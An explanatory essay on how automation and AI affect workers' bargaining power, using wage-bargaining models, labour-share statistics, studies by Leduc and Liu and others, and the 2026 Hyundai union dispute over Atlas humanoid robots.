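# Labour Bargaining Power After Automation: Strikes, Profit Sharing and the Ownership of Compute

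## What gives workers bargaining power

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because that party would lose something without a deal. Most working people have some of it because their employer needs their labour and loses money on any day they decline to supply it. Governments also depend on their people's work, which may be partly why ordinary people have political influence. Automation can weaken workers' leverage by giving employers another way to get the work done. Understanding how that leverage works helps in judging proposals to replace it, which range from profit sharing and public investment funds to giving each citizen a claim on the chips that run AI systems.

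Workers' bargaining power is easiest to see in a strike. When workers stop together, output stops, and each day the employer loses sales and the workers lose pay. The strike ends when one side decides that a deal would cost it less than holding out. Most wage bargains are reached without a strike, but both sides have a rough idea of what one would cost, and that affects the wage they agree on.

### The wage bargain in numbers

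A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement. Economists also call this the disagreement payoff or the outside option. The surplus is what an agreement is worth to both sides together, beyond their fallbacks. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 a rule for dividing it, and Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, sets out the standard version. Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its fallback, and the solution is the split that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If the sides need not count equally, the rule for wages becomes:

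wage = worker's fallback + β × surplus

Here β (beta) is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker, between 0 and 1. Economists often call β alone "bargaining power", but workers can also get better terms if their own fallback improves or the employer's gets worse.

In a simple example, a firm's output per worker is worth 100 a day with its workers and 0 without them. The worker's fallback is 20 a day, and β, the worker's share of the surplus, is one half. The surplus is 100 − 20 − 0 = 80, so the wage is 20 + 40 = 60 and the firm keeps 40. Each side gains 40 at that wage, and the product of their gains is 1,600, compared with 1,500 at a wage of 50 or 70. A strike costs the firm 40 a day, because it loses 100 of output but saves 60 in wages. It also costs the worker 40 a day, because the worker loses the wage of 60 but has the fallback of 20. The firm's fallback matters as much as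 the worker's. A machine that kept some output going without workers would raise the firm's fallback and lower the wage.

Now suppose the firm offers 50, the union holds out for 60, and the contract covers 250 working days. If the firm concedes at once, it earns 40 a day. If it breaks the strike, it earns 50 a day, but only on the days that remain, so it gains only if the strike lasts fewer than 50 days. The workers, living on 20 a day while on strike, gain if they win within about 62 days. Without that 20, their limit falls to about 41 days, below the firm's. Whether the workers can outlast the firm then depends on the strike fund, the money a union sets aside to pay members who are on strike.

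Smith (1776), in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, argued that masters could hold out longer than workmen. A master could generally live for a year or two on accumulated stock, while many workmen could not last a week without employment. Smith wrote that each might need the other equally in the long run, but that for the master "the necessity is not so immediate".

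*Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth, 1991) models how endurance affects wages. A union and a firm take turns making offers, and the union has strike pay for a limited time. If the strike pay never ran out and offers followed each other quickly, the wage would be half of output plus half of strike pay, or 60 in the example. With no strike pay it would be 50, and with a limited fund it falls in between. If a job elsewhere pays less than 50, it doesn't affect the wage, because workers do better by continuing to bargain and their threat to leave isn't credible. If it pays between 50 and 60, workers would take it once the fund ran out, and the bargained wage is a weighted average of 60 and the pay elsewhere.

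The weights depend on how heavily the parties discount the future. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a strike fund that lasts six months closes only about a fortieth of the gap between 50 and 60. The effect is small because workers in Barth's model can strike without income for as long as they like. Smith's workmen could not, and a model in which strikers needed income to survive would presumably give the fund a much larger role.

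There is good evidence against taking the Nash formula too literally. With β at one half, it predicts that an extra dollar of fallback raises the wage by 50 cents. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues tested this using four large reforms of unemployment benefit in Austria. Wages rose by less than one cent per extra dollar of benefit, where the usual Nash model predicts 24 to 48 cents. The result held even for low-paid workers and for those likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Barth's empty threat is one possible explanation. If workers would rather hold out than quit, what they would get after quitting matters little. The relevant fallback may be what they can live on during the dispute.

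### Why strikes happen at all

If a firm and a union can both predict the deal that would end a strike, they could sign it at the start and avoid the cost of the strike. Strikes happen anyway, which economists call Hicks's paradox, after John Hicks, who attributed most strikes to faulty negotiation. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) review later explanations in *Why Are There Strikes?*. The dominant one is that the firm knows its own profits and the union does not. Every firm has a reason to claim that its profits are low, and a strike tests that claim because a stoppage costs a profitable firm more and gives it more reason to settle. One objection is that a firm in real trouble could show the union its accounts.

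Chun and colleagues also offer a model that explains strikes without assuming that either side has private information. In it, a union that loses a strike may dissolve, so a single dispute can shift power between the two sides for years. The more the two sides care about the future, the more likely they are to fight now. In other models, a strike is a contest of endurance in which neither side knows how much the other can bear.

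Strikes don't guarantee better terms, either. Rosenfeld, in *Desperate measures*, used records of nearly every authorised work stoppage in the United States from 1984 to 2002 and found that strikes no longer raised pay, though they had in earlier decades, even in industries and regions where unions remained relatively well established. A strike hurts the strikers whether or not it succeeds, and it improves their terms only if the employer would rather pay than wait it out.

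### One refusal and many

A single worker who refuses a deal usually threatens little, because colleagues cover part of the work and the firm hires someone else. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that a worker's "productivity" measures this threat, meaning how far production would fall if that person left and the next available worker stepped in. Suppose one departure in the example costs the firm 30 a day instead of 100. The surplus from keeping that worker is then 10, and the wage is 20 + 5 = 25. If everybody refuses together, the firm again stands to lose 100 per head, and the wage is 60, although the workers are no more skilled or productive than before.

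In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) named two sources of workers' power. *Associational power* comes from organising collectively, for example in unions, political parties or works councils (which represent staff inside a firm). The step from 25 to 60 is an example of associational power. *Structural power* comes simply from workers' position in the economic system. They may be scarce, or a key industry may depend on their jobs.

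Scarce labour can give workers some of the bargaining power that a union would. Smith observed that when demand for labour keeps growing, workers have no need to band together, because employers bid against one another to hire them. A tight labour market also makes a dispute easier to endure, since strikers can find other income. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) reports that strikes over American union contracts are more likely after unemployment falls, which this would help explain, and also after real wages drop. The alternative to striking is to hold out, which means staying at work under the expired contract while talks go on, and this becomes less attractive as inflation erodes the old wage.

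A small group of workers can have a lot of bargaining power if many others depend on their work. If the crane drivers at a port stop work, ships can't unload, and factories soon run short of the parts on board. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure this "disruptive potential" with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. According to New Politics' *In Search of Worker Strategy*, Perrone found that workers' position in the economy had some effect on their wages but little on their readiness to strike. This surprised Perrone, though it is roughly what one would expect if employers raise wages to avoid strikes. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper from August 2026, extends the method from industries to occupations. It combines US input-output tables with employment data to trace how a disruption in one occupation could spread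 to others.

The law affects how much of this power workers can use. In Smith's Britain, Parliament had passed many acts against combining to raise wages and none against combining to lower them. *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) estimates that worker power in the postwar United States rose from the 1940s to the 1970s, while institutional support for labour was growing, and then declined along with unions, minimum wages and top tax rates. Jacobo infers worker power by finding the values that make a model reproduce the economic record, so the estimates alone cannot show that power drove the outcomes. Their match with the separate history of labour institutions is more persuasive evidence.

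Wright proposed that employers do best when workers are disorganised and do worse as unions gain strength, but that past some threshold their position begins to improve again, tracing a reverse J. Strong unions can help firms solve problems they handle badly alone, such as training, and workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. In the formula's terms, organisation can increase the surplus as well as workers' share of it. Wright illustrated this theoretical model with examples but did not test it systematically.

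### What share of income goes to labour

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, and the rest is the capital share. In the base example the labour share is 60 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the American figure at 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives 66.2 per cent for the end of 1960. Most of the fall is fairly recent. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (*US labor share of national income falls to record low*, EconoTimes, 2026).

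These figures cover the output of businesses outside farming. A second measure compares employees' pay and benefits with gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. It was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

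It is harder to say how much of the fall in the labour share reflects lost bargaining power. Researchers have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition, the growth of finance, dominant firms and automation. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that all of these work mainly by weakening workers' bargaining position. They measure that position by the cost of job loss, the income a worker loses over a year because of unemployment. In American data from 1960 to 2016, a higher cost went with a lower labour share. The long-run relationship held across a range of checks, but the short-run one was sensitive to which other variables they controlled for.

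This seems to conflict with the Austrian evidence, where higher unemployment benefits had almost no effect on wages. The two findings may be compatible, because the cost of job loss also rises when new jobs are hard to find. A shortage of jobs could therefore weaken workers even if benefit levels don't matter. The Austrian study is the better test of cause and effect, but it covers only benefits.

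### Income, ownership and the ability to withhold

Hale described income in general, including wages, as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons," and he used "coercive" without any moral judgment. Workers can withhold their labour, and the owner of a factory can withhold the factory because the law forbids anyone else to use it without the owner's consent. In Hale's view, the law neither creates nor destroys workers' actual power to stop working, whereas an owner's power to keep others out depends on the state enforcing it.

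As machines take over more work, compute makes up a growing share of what employers need. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. Most of these chips sit in data centres, large buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections.

- **An income from it**, such as a monthly payment out of its profits. The payment may be generous, but someone who thinks it too small has nothing to refuse.
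- **Ownership of part of it**, such as a few shares in the company that runs it. A small shareholder can collect dividends, sell the shares and vote, but cannot take a single chip out of service.
- **The ability to withhold something it needs or supplies.** A citizen with the right to lease out a set amount of compute, or to leave it idle, would have this. So does a technician who keeps the cooling running, while owning nothing in the building, for as long as the building needs technicians.

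The three often go together, and a sole owner of a data centre has them all, but a person can also have some without the others. Bargaining power in the sense of the wage example comes from the ability to withhold, and even that may give one person alone little power. If a single citizen withheld a tiny share of compute, users could rent the same amount from somebody else, much as a firm can replace one worker who walks out. Citizens would probably have to withhold their shares together to have a noticeable effect.

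## How a replacement machine changes the wage bargain

Take the firm whose workers each produce 100 a day, and suppose a supplier starts selling a machine that can do one worker's whole job. It costs c a day, counting purchase, power and upkeep. If wage talks fail, the firm can now run the machine and keep 100 − c, so that is its new fallback. The worker's fallback is still 20. The surplus shrinks from 80 to 100 − 20 − (100 − c), which is c − 20, and with an equal split the result is:

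wage = 20 + (c − 20)/2

| Machine's cost per day | Firm's fallback | Surplus | Wage | Firm's loss per strike day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 25 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

When the machine costs 70 a day to run, the firm pays a wage of 45 and keeps 55. During a strike it would run the machine and keep 30, so the strike costs it 25 a day. If the machine costs 30 a day, a strike costs the firm only 5 a day. If the machine costs less than 20 a day, it is cheaper than the lowest wage any worker would accept, and the firm hires nobody.

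The wage can never exceed the machine's cost, c, even if a union wins the whole surplus. The wage also no longer depends on the worker's output. If workers and machines both became twice as productive, the wage would stay the same and the firm would keep the extra 100. At a machine cost of 30, a united workforce earns 25, the same as one easily replaced worker earned when bargaining alone, so the machine has cancelled the gain from bargaining together.

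The firm never buys the machine at 70, because workers at 45 are cheaper, but the option to buy it at that price has still lowered each worker's pay by 15 a day. Lower wages can slow automation in this way, but only by making people as cheap as the machines that would replace them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models many firms automating at once, describes an end point where workers who keep their jobs earn little more than the AI would cost.

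An unused machine's effect on wages depends on when the firm could use it. The formula assumes the firm could run it during the dispute. If the firm would instead have to install it and dismiss the workers for good, Barth's point about empty threats to quit also applies to the employer. Without a machine, the firm earns 40 at a wage of 60. A machine costing 70 would leave it only 30, so the threat isn't credible and the wage stays at 60. A machine costing 30 would leave it 70, and workers would have to match that by accepting a wage of 30. In this version, the machine has no effect until its cost falls below the existing wage, after which the wage equals the machine's cost. The Austrian finding that better unemployment benefits barely changed wages is some reason to take this version seriously. The ceiling on the wage is the same in both versions.

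Most machines do only part of a job. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The expense tool frees time for the rest of the job, so it reduces demand for labour less than automatic switching did and may increase it. If a nearly free tool raised output per worker from 100 to 120 and the job still needed a person, the surplus would be 100 and the wage would rise from 60 to 70.

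### Leduc and Liu's model

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, built the threat of replacement into a model of the whole US labour market. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. In their model, firms and job seekers need time to find each other, and each quarter runs as follows:

1. A firm with an unfilled job draws a random cost of installing a robot. If the cost is less than the gain from automating, the firm installs the robot and stops recruiting.
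2. Otherwise it advertises the job, and it may or may not find a worker.
3. If it finds one, the two sides split the surplus. The firm's fallback is the value of leaving the job vacant.
4. If it finds nobody, it keeps the vacancy and draws a new installation cost the next quarter.

The threat enters through the value of a vacancy. Leaving out the discounting of future income, this is:

value of a vacancy = (chance of hiring × value of a filled job) + (chance of not hiring × value of next quarter's options) − cost of advertising

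A firm that turns a worker away can install a robot next quarter, if installation turns out to be cheap enough, or leave the job open. When robots become more profitable, a vacancy is worth more, so the firm loses less by turning a worker away and the bargained wage falls, even if the firm installs no robots. Automation is also more profitable in booms, so the threat of it grows when a shortage of workers would normally push wages up.

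Leduc and Liu assumed much of what matters for the bargain. They gave workers half the surplus, treated a robot as a perfect substitute for a worker, and set its running cost at 98 per cent of the value of its output. They let robots fill vacant jobs but not take occupied ones. They then estimated the costs of creating a vacancy and installing a robot, along with the size and persistence of four kinds of economic shock, by fitting the model to quarterly US data on unemployment, vacancies, wage growth and productivity growth from 1985 to 2018. None of these series counts robots, so they inferred automation from the movements of the other variables. In the model's long run, robots produce about 24 per cent of output.

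The best-known result comes from Leduc and Liu's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a short FRBSF Economic Letter for general readers. The US labour share fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to 56 per cent in 2018. With automation held at its long-run average, the model's figure for 2018 is about 59.5 per cent, so automation would account for roughly half the fall. This attribution is uncertain because, according to a footnote in the 2020 paper, the model concerns the labour share's movements over the business cycle, not its trend, and a decline lasting 18 years looks much more like a trend.

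The 2020 paper also estimates that, over the shorter period from 2013 to 2018, automation reduced cumulative real wage growth by roughly 10 per cent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Robots raise employment in this model because a firm that finds no suitable worker may be able to install a robot instead. This makes it less risky to open a job, so firms create more vacancies, and people fill some of them.

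This employment result depends on the rule that robots take only vacant jobs. Leduc and Liu defend the rule by reporting that a version in which robots replace existing workers fitted the data much worse. But those data end in 2018, and the employment result gives little guidance on a technology that lets firms lay off people they already employ. Even with the rule, better robots increase unemployment in a variant of the model where hiring is cheaper and jobs end much sooner.

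The journal version of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) uses the threat of automation mainly to explain why wages move so little over the business cycle while unemployment moves so much. The estimated effect seems to have shrunk between drafts. In the 2020 version, removing automation reduced the swings in vacancies per unemployed person, relative to swings in wages, by about three-quarters. In a February 2023 draft, the reduction was 36 per cent, according to progress.org's summary of the paper.

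### Evidence from the United States and Germany

A direct test is whether wages are lower in jobs that machines could do but mostly don't yet. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) looked for this by combining the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. According to Leduc and Liu, the comparison used data from 2013 and showed that wages had grown more slowly in the more automatable occupations, after controlling for workers' observable characteristics. Arnoud concludes that the threat of automation lowers pay even where firms have not adopted the technology. Experience in an occupation also earned a smaller premium when machines could do the work.

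These comparisons across occupations may not isolate the effect of automation, because jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, or may have lost ground for other reasons. Much of the other evidence that Leduc and Liu cite concerns robots already in use. One of these studies, by Graetz and Michaels, covered 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that industrial robots raised wages, though by much less than they raised productivity.

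Arnoud also found that the threat lowered wages more where unions were stronger, as the wage formula predicts. The threat lowers the wage by β × (100 − c), so the loss is larger for workers who get a larger share of the surplus. At a machine cost of 70, a union that gets half the surplus loses 15 a day, while one that gets a quarter loses 7.50.

German manufacturing seems to show the reverse. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) measured employers' power by the *markdown*, the revenue that one more worker brings in divided by that worker's wage. The markdown averaged 1.27 from 1997 to 2018, so workers received about 79 cents of each extra euro they generated. Byambasuren then tested whether markdowns rose faster in districts whose mix of industries exposed them to more robots, measuring exposure with robots in the car industry. Because local conditions could affect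 both robot purchases and wages, Byambasuren used only the part of German exposure that could be predicted from robot adoption in six other European countries.

Only about 7 per cent of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018. A district's exposure to robots therefore partly measures the threat that employers could install them, although it can't fully separate that threat from actual installations. Across all districts, the effect of exposure on markdowns was almost exactly zero, and its effects on wages were too small to distinguish from zero.

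The clearest effect was on routine workers in East German districts with below-median union coverage. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised their markdown by 0.05. At the average markdown of 1.27, that increase would cut a worker's share of the extra euro from 79 cents to about 76. For routine workers in districts with higher union coverage, the estimates were about a tenth as large and statistically insignificant.

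This result is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Byambasuren made twelve estimates, covering three kinds of worker in four groups of districts, so there is a considerable risk of a chance finding. Foreign robot adoption was also a fairly weak predictor of exposure in the low-union eastern districts. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from about 0.02 to 0.11, and after Byambasuren added robots from other industries, the estimate was insignificant under the more cautious of two standard errors.

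If both union findings are right, they may differ partly because they measure different things. In the example, a machine at 70 lowers the wage twice as much when workers get half the surplus as when they get a quarter, but the ratio of output to wage rises by nearly the same amount, 0.56 against 0.58. The choice of measure can't account for a tenfold difference, though. Where German unions and works councils are strong, they may also weaken the threat of replacement by making it harder for firms to replace people.

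Pay in an occupation can rise for a time when a machine threatens to replace its workers. Byambasuren cites work by Cavounidis and colleagues on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were about to replace them. Young workers avoided the trade, and those who entered it earned more to compensate for its poor prospects. The prospect of automation can therefore make labour scarcer as well as easier to replace.

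### What studies of AI exposure can show

Studies of AI exposure (how far AI could do or change the tasks in a job) have so far mostly compared pay levels. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) found that better-paid US occupations tend to be more exposed. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found higher wages where AI exposure was greater, and lower wages where exposure to older forms of automation was greater.

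Neither finding is evidence that AI strengthens workers in wage talks. AI can do many of the office and professional tasks that paid well before it arrived, and the 2026 study found exposed work concentrated in cities. Exposure also covers uses with opposite effects on the wage bargain. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) distinguishes automation, which directly replaces human labour, from augmentation, which makes people's work more efficient without replacing them. Automation improves an employer's fallback, whereas augmentation is more like the expense-report tool.

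A better test would follow the same jobs over time. Union contracts expire on different dates, so researchers could compare contracts renewed just before and just after AI became able to do the work at a known cost. If the threat of replacement matters, unions should settle for less in the later contracts, even at firms that haven't adopted the AI.

### Technology or policy?

Another explanation for workers' weaker position is policy and the decline of unions. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance*, estimated US workers' *labour rents*, the pay they earn above what they would get without bargaining power. They measured these rents from the higher wages of union members, employees of large firms and workers in high-paying industries, compared with similar workers elsewhere. In American corporations outside finance, labour rents fell from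 11 per cent of net value added in 1987 to 6 per cent in 2016. A fall of that size could explain the entire decline in those corporations' labour share, measured after depreciation.

Across 53 industries, the labour share fell more and profitability rose more where workers lost more rents. Rents also explained these changes better than the concentration of sales among a few firms. This is good evidence that workers lost power, but it does not show why. Stansbury and Summers list competition from technology among the causes, along with weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and pressure from shareholders to cut labour costs.

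Pay data alone can't show whether a wage fell because of a replacement machine or because the workers' share of the surplus shrank. In the wage example, a machine costing 70 lowers the wage from 60 to 45. With no machine, the wage would also be 45 if the workers' share fell from 50 to about 31 per cent, say because a new law weakened their union. Measured rents fall by 15 in both cases.

The two causes have opposite effects on the firm's loss from a strike. The machine reduces that loss from 40 to 25 a day, while a weaker union with no machine raises it to 55, because the firm then earns 55 a day with its workers and still nothing without them. Strikes should therefore have become less costly to employers if machines are responsible, and more costly if policy is, though workers would be less able to start or sustain them. Data on employers' losses during strikes could help distinguish the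 two causes.

In answers to readers' questions about the paper, Stansbury and Summers agree that technology affects firms' outside options. They give four reasons for thinking that much of the decline in worker power had other causes:

- Countries with arguably similar exposure to technology and trade had very different trends in union membership.
- Union membership in the United States fell by similar proportions in industries that face foreign competition and in those that don't.
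- The manufacturing industries where wage premiums fell most were not those where import competition grew most.
- There is direct evidence of changes in law and corporate practice, such as weaker enforcement of labour law and the spread of "right-to-work" laws, which bar contracts that require workers to pay union fees.

The two points about foreign competition help to rule out trade, but they aren't evidence about the effect of machines. The comparison between countries is stronger evidence because it shows that the technology available in rich countries didn't force union membership down in all of them, though membership is only one part of bargaining power.

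In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that technology had little to do with slow wage growth. If machines had been replacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should have grown quickly, but it grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, compared with 2.4 to 4.1 per cent in the business cycles from 1948 to 1973. In the late 1990s, the internet spread, productivity growth picked up and most workers' wages rose. Bivens and Zipperer attribute the wage gains to very low unemployment.

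The productivity argument is evidence against the claim that machines replaced workers in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the threat of replacement lowers wages, because a machine that a firm never installs adds nothing to output. In the example, each worker produces 100 whether the wage is 60 or 45.

The late 1990s are harder to account for, but both forces could have been affecting wages. If plentiful jobs raised the worker's fallback from 20 to 40, the wage with a machine at 70 would be 40 + 15 = 55, most of the way back to 60. Bivens and Zipperer, writing in March 2024, allowed that AI might turn out to be different but saw no evidence of it.

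The timing gives some support to the view that technology, rather than union decline, lowered the labour share. Private-sector union membership in the United States peaked in the 1950s at over a third of workers and had fallen to about 6 per cent by 2020. Much of that decline came before 2000, but the labour share of the whole nonfarm business sector began its long fall only after that year.

In *Back to the Surplus*, Jacobo (2022) fitted a model that includes both automation and weaker labour institutions to the postwar US economy, and found that neither alone could explain how it had changed. Automation can account for much of the fall in the labour share after 2000, but not for the higher profits and lower unemployment since the early 1980s. Weaker labour institutions can explain those two changes, but not the changes in the amount of capital used per unit of output. In the model, firms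 also have more reason to automate when institutions hold wages up.

Weak bargaining alone did not reproduce the effects of automation when Leduc and Liu removed automation from their model and halved the workers' share of the surplus. In a boom set off by firms and households putting more value on future income, wages and the labour share rose in this version but fell in the version with automation. This suggests that a weak union and a replacement machine affect wages and the labour share differently over the business cycle, but only if the rest of the model is right.

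Comparing places that have the same machines but different institutions would give more convincing evidence. *Automation and occupational wage trends* follows wages in routine jobs across 15 rich countries and the 50 US states from the 1980s onward, and tests whether collective bargaining coverage changed how those wages grew. Its findings suggest that coverage affected wage growth, which a purely technological explanation would not predict. Byambasuren's comparison of German districts takes the same approach on a smaller scale.

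Researchers can also hold institutions constant and let the price of machines vary. According to progress.org's summary, Leduc and Liu did something like this in a 2023 draft covering 15 US industries from 2001 to 2019. When computer equipment became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in the industries that were easier to automate, even after controls for union membership and offshoring. The same test with wages as the outcome would bear more directly on the dispute.

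Even if policy explains most of the past decline, it may be less able to reverse that decline as machines become cheaper. With no machine, restoring the union's half of the surplus raises the wage from 45 back to 60. If a machine costs 70, a union strong enough to take the whole surplus could get a wage of 70. If the machine costs 30, the same union could raise the wage only from 25 to 30.

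## Strikes over machines and the law on replacing strikers

A union has the most bargaining power before a cheap replacement for its members reaches their workplace. In 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, tried to settle the terms for humanoid robots. The first ones were due to start work about two years later, in the United States.

### The Hyundai dispute

Hyundai Motor Group unveiled the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in January 2026. The group plans to mass-produce humanoids and use them in its own plants (Axios, *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*, 2026). Atlas will start at a plant in Georgia by 2028, and Boston Dynamics (2026) gives 2030 as the target for expanding to other countries. According to Carscoops' *Hyundai Workers Go On Strike For The First Time In A Decade*,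 Atlas's first job will be parts sequencing, or putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai expects it to assemble components by 2030.

An Atlas costs about $130,000, according to AFMA, an Australian industry association, and one expert expected it to pay for itself within two years. Spread over five years, the price alone comes to $26,000 a year. A Hyundai worker in Korea earns roughly $60,000 a year, based on the average base pay and the union's valuation of the 2026 settlement reported in the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026). The comparison leaves out power and maintenance and assumes that one Atlas could do a worker's whole job, which nobody expects in 2028. Even so, the difference helps explain why the union wanted an early agreement.

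Hyundai Motor's Korean union warned in an internal letter of 22 January that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without a labour-management agreement (Reuters, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). The union then demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI in the annual wage talks (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). It also wanted higher base pay, later retirement and bonuses equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, or more than 3 trillion won (about $2 billion).

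*Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, after 11 rounds of talks, 92 per cent voted to authorise a strike. This figure is probably a share of the votes cast, because Lee puts support at just over 86 per cent of all members, who number about 40,000.

The stoppages began on 13 July. Day and night crews stopped work two hours early for three days, and Humanoid Guide's *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment* reports that they later extended this to four hours. On 21 August both shifts struck for a full eight hours, the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Each shift stopped for a total of 60 hours, so the plants lost about 120 hours of production. Industry sources in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) estimated the losses at around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales.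 Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives a lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won. The lost profit would be smaller than either estimate, since an idle plant uses fewer parts and Hyundai may have made up some sales later.

Hyundai denied that the strikes were about robots. The company said in a statement that the union's demands focused on matters such as wages, bonuses and the retirement age, according to Ars Technica's *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026) reported that the company also said the possible use of robots in Korea was not part of the negotiations and that it would discuss any expansion beyond Georgia with workers' representatives. By contrast, Yoo's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike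 over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) presented the July stoppages as a strike against Atlas.

Both accounts seem too simple. Robots were among the union's demands in June, and the final agreement has a passage on them, so the two sides must have discussed them. But most of the demands were familiar, and the union had held partial strikes over its 2025 contract, before Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas. The dispute would probably have happened without robots, though perhaps in a milder form.

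### What the union won

Hyundai Motor and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms.

| Union's demand | Settlement |
|---|---|
| 149,600 won a month more in base pay | 100,000 won (about $72) |
| Performance bonuses equal to 30 per cent of net profit | 400 per cent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 company shares |
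| Larger regular bonuses | Put off until the 2027 talks |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Only if the law changes |
| Reinstatement of dismissed members | Refused |
| Guaranteed jobs and conditions in connection with AI | Information about new technology, a joint response to change, and 500 new production workers |

Workers also received 500,000 won in welfare points and, from 2027, an extra 200,000 won in holiday allowance. Hyundai agreed to lift ten court attachments, worth 21.17 billion won, that it had obtained to secure damages claims over past union action. The two sides left the question of changing from hourly pay to a monthly salary for the medium to long term. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) connects this question to the worry that robots would reduce overtime.

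On base pay, the company moved less than a third of the way from its earlier offer of 80,000 won to the union's original demand. The Korea Daily estimates that the performance pay comes to around 15 per cent of operating profit. The union had asked for a percentage of net profit, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with its demand. About 62 per cent of those who voted on 31 August, or slightly under half of all members, approved the contract.

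The union won very little on robots. Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technology and to respond with the union to changes in the industry. None of the reported terms protects existing jobs, limits the number of robots or requires the union's consent before a robot enters a plant. The company said the union agreed that robotics and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines such as robots) are essential to Hyundai's survival. That may make it harder for the union to refuse Atlas outright later.

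Lee presents the 500 jobs as a way to ease fears of job losses. They equal just over 1 per cent of the union's membership, and Hyundai will fill them in late 2027 and 2028. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, points out that Hyundai has shed nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports a more favourable analysis, in which the two sides traded the speed of the factories' transformation against job security. The hiring promise supports the claim about job security, but the reported terms include nothing about speed.

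The union kept its ability to stop production in Korea, and it will bargain again in 2027, before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia. The Georgia plant could weaken the union's bargaining position even if no robot ever enters a Korean factory. If Atlas helps Hyundai make more cars in Georgia, and those cars can replace some of the Korean output, a strike in Korea will cost the company less.

### When output continues without the strikers

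Samsung Electronics faced its first strike in July 2024. The National Samsung Electronics Union, which had about 30,000 members, called a three-day walkout and then extended it indefinitely. The union counted about 6,500 participants at the start, many from the chip business. It said the strike had disrupted production, while Samsung said output had not suffered. The market research firm TrendForce had predicted that a one-day stoppage in June would have little effect, partly because Samsung's chip plants are heavily automated and need few workers to run. Participation fell, and the union sent its members back to work in early August without a deal.

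Samsung had an obvious reason to play down any damage, but the outcome fits its account better than the union's. If the strike had been cutting output heavily each day, the union would have had little reason to end it without concessions. The strike was a limited test, though, because most employees kept working and it lasted less than a month. Automated plants still need engineers to maintain equipment and deal with faults, and a longer stoppage by those engineers might have gone differently. In 2026, Samsung's workers won record bonuses in a dispute over chip profits, so they still had leverage despite automated production.

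In August 1983, about 675,000 American telephone workers in the Bell System went on strike for three weeks, but automatic switches kept connecting calls that customers dialled themselves. The strike mainly affected operator assistance, installations and repairs, which still needed people.

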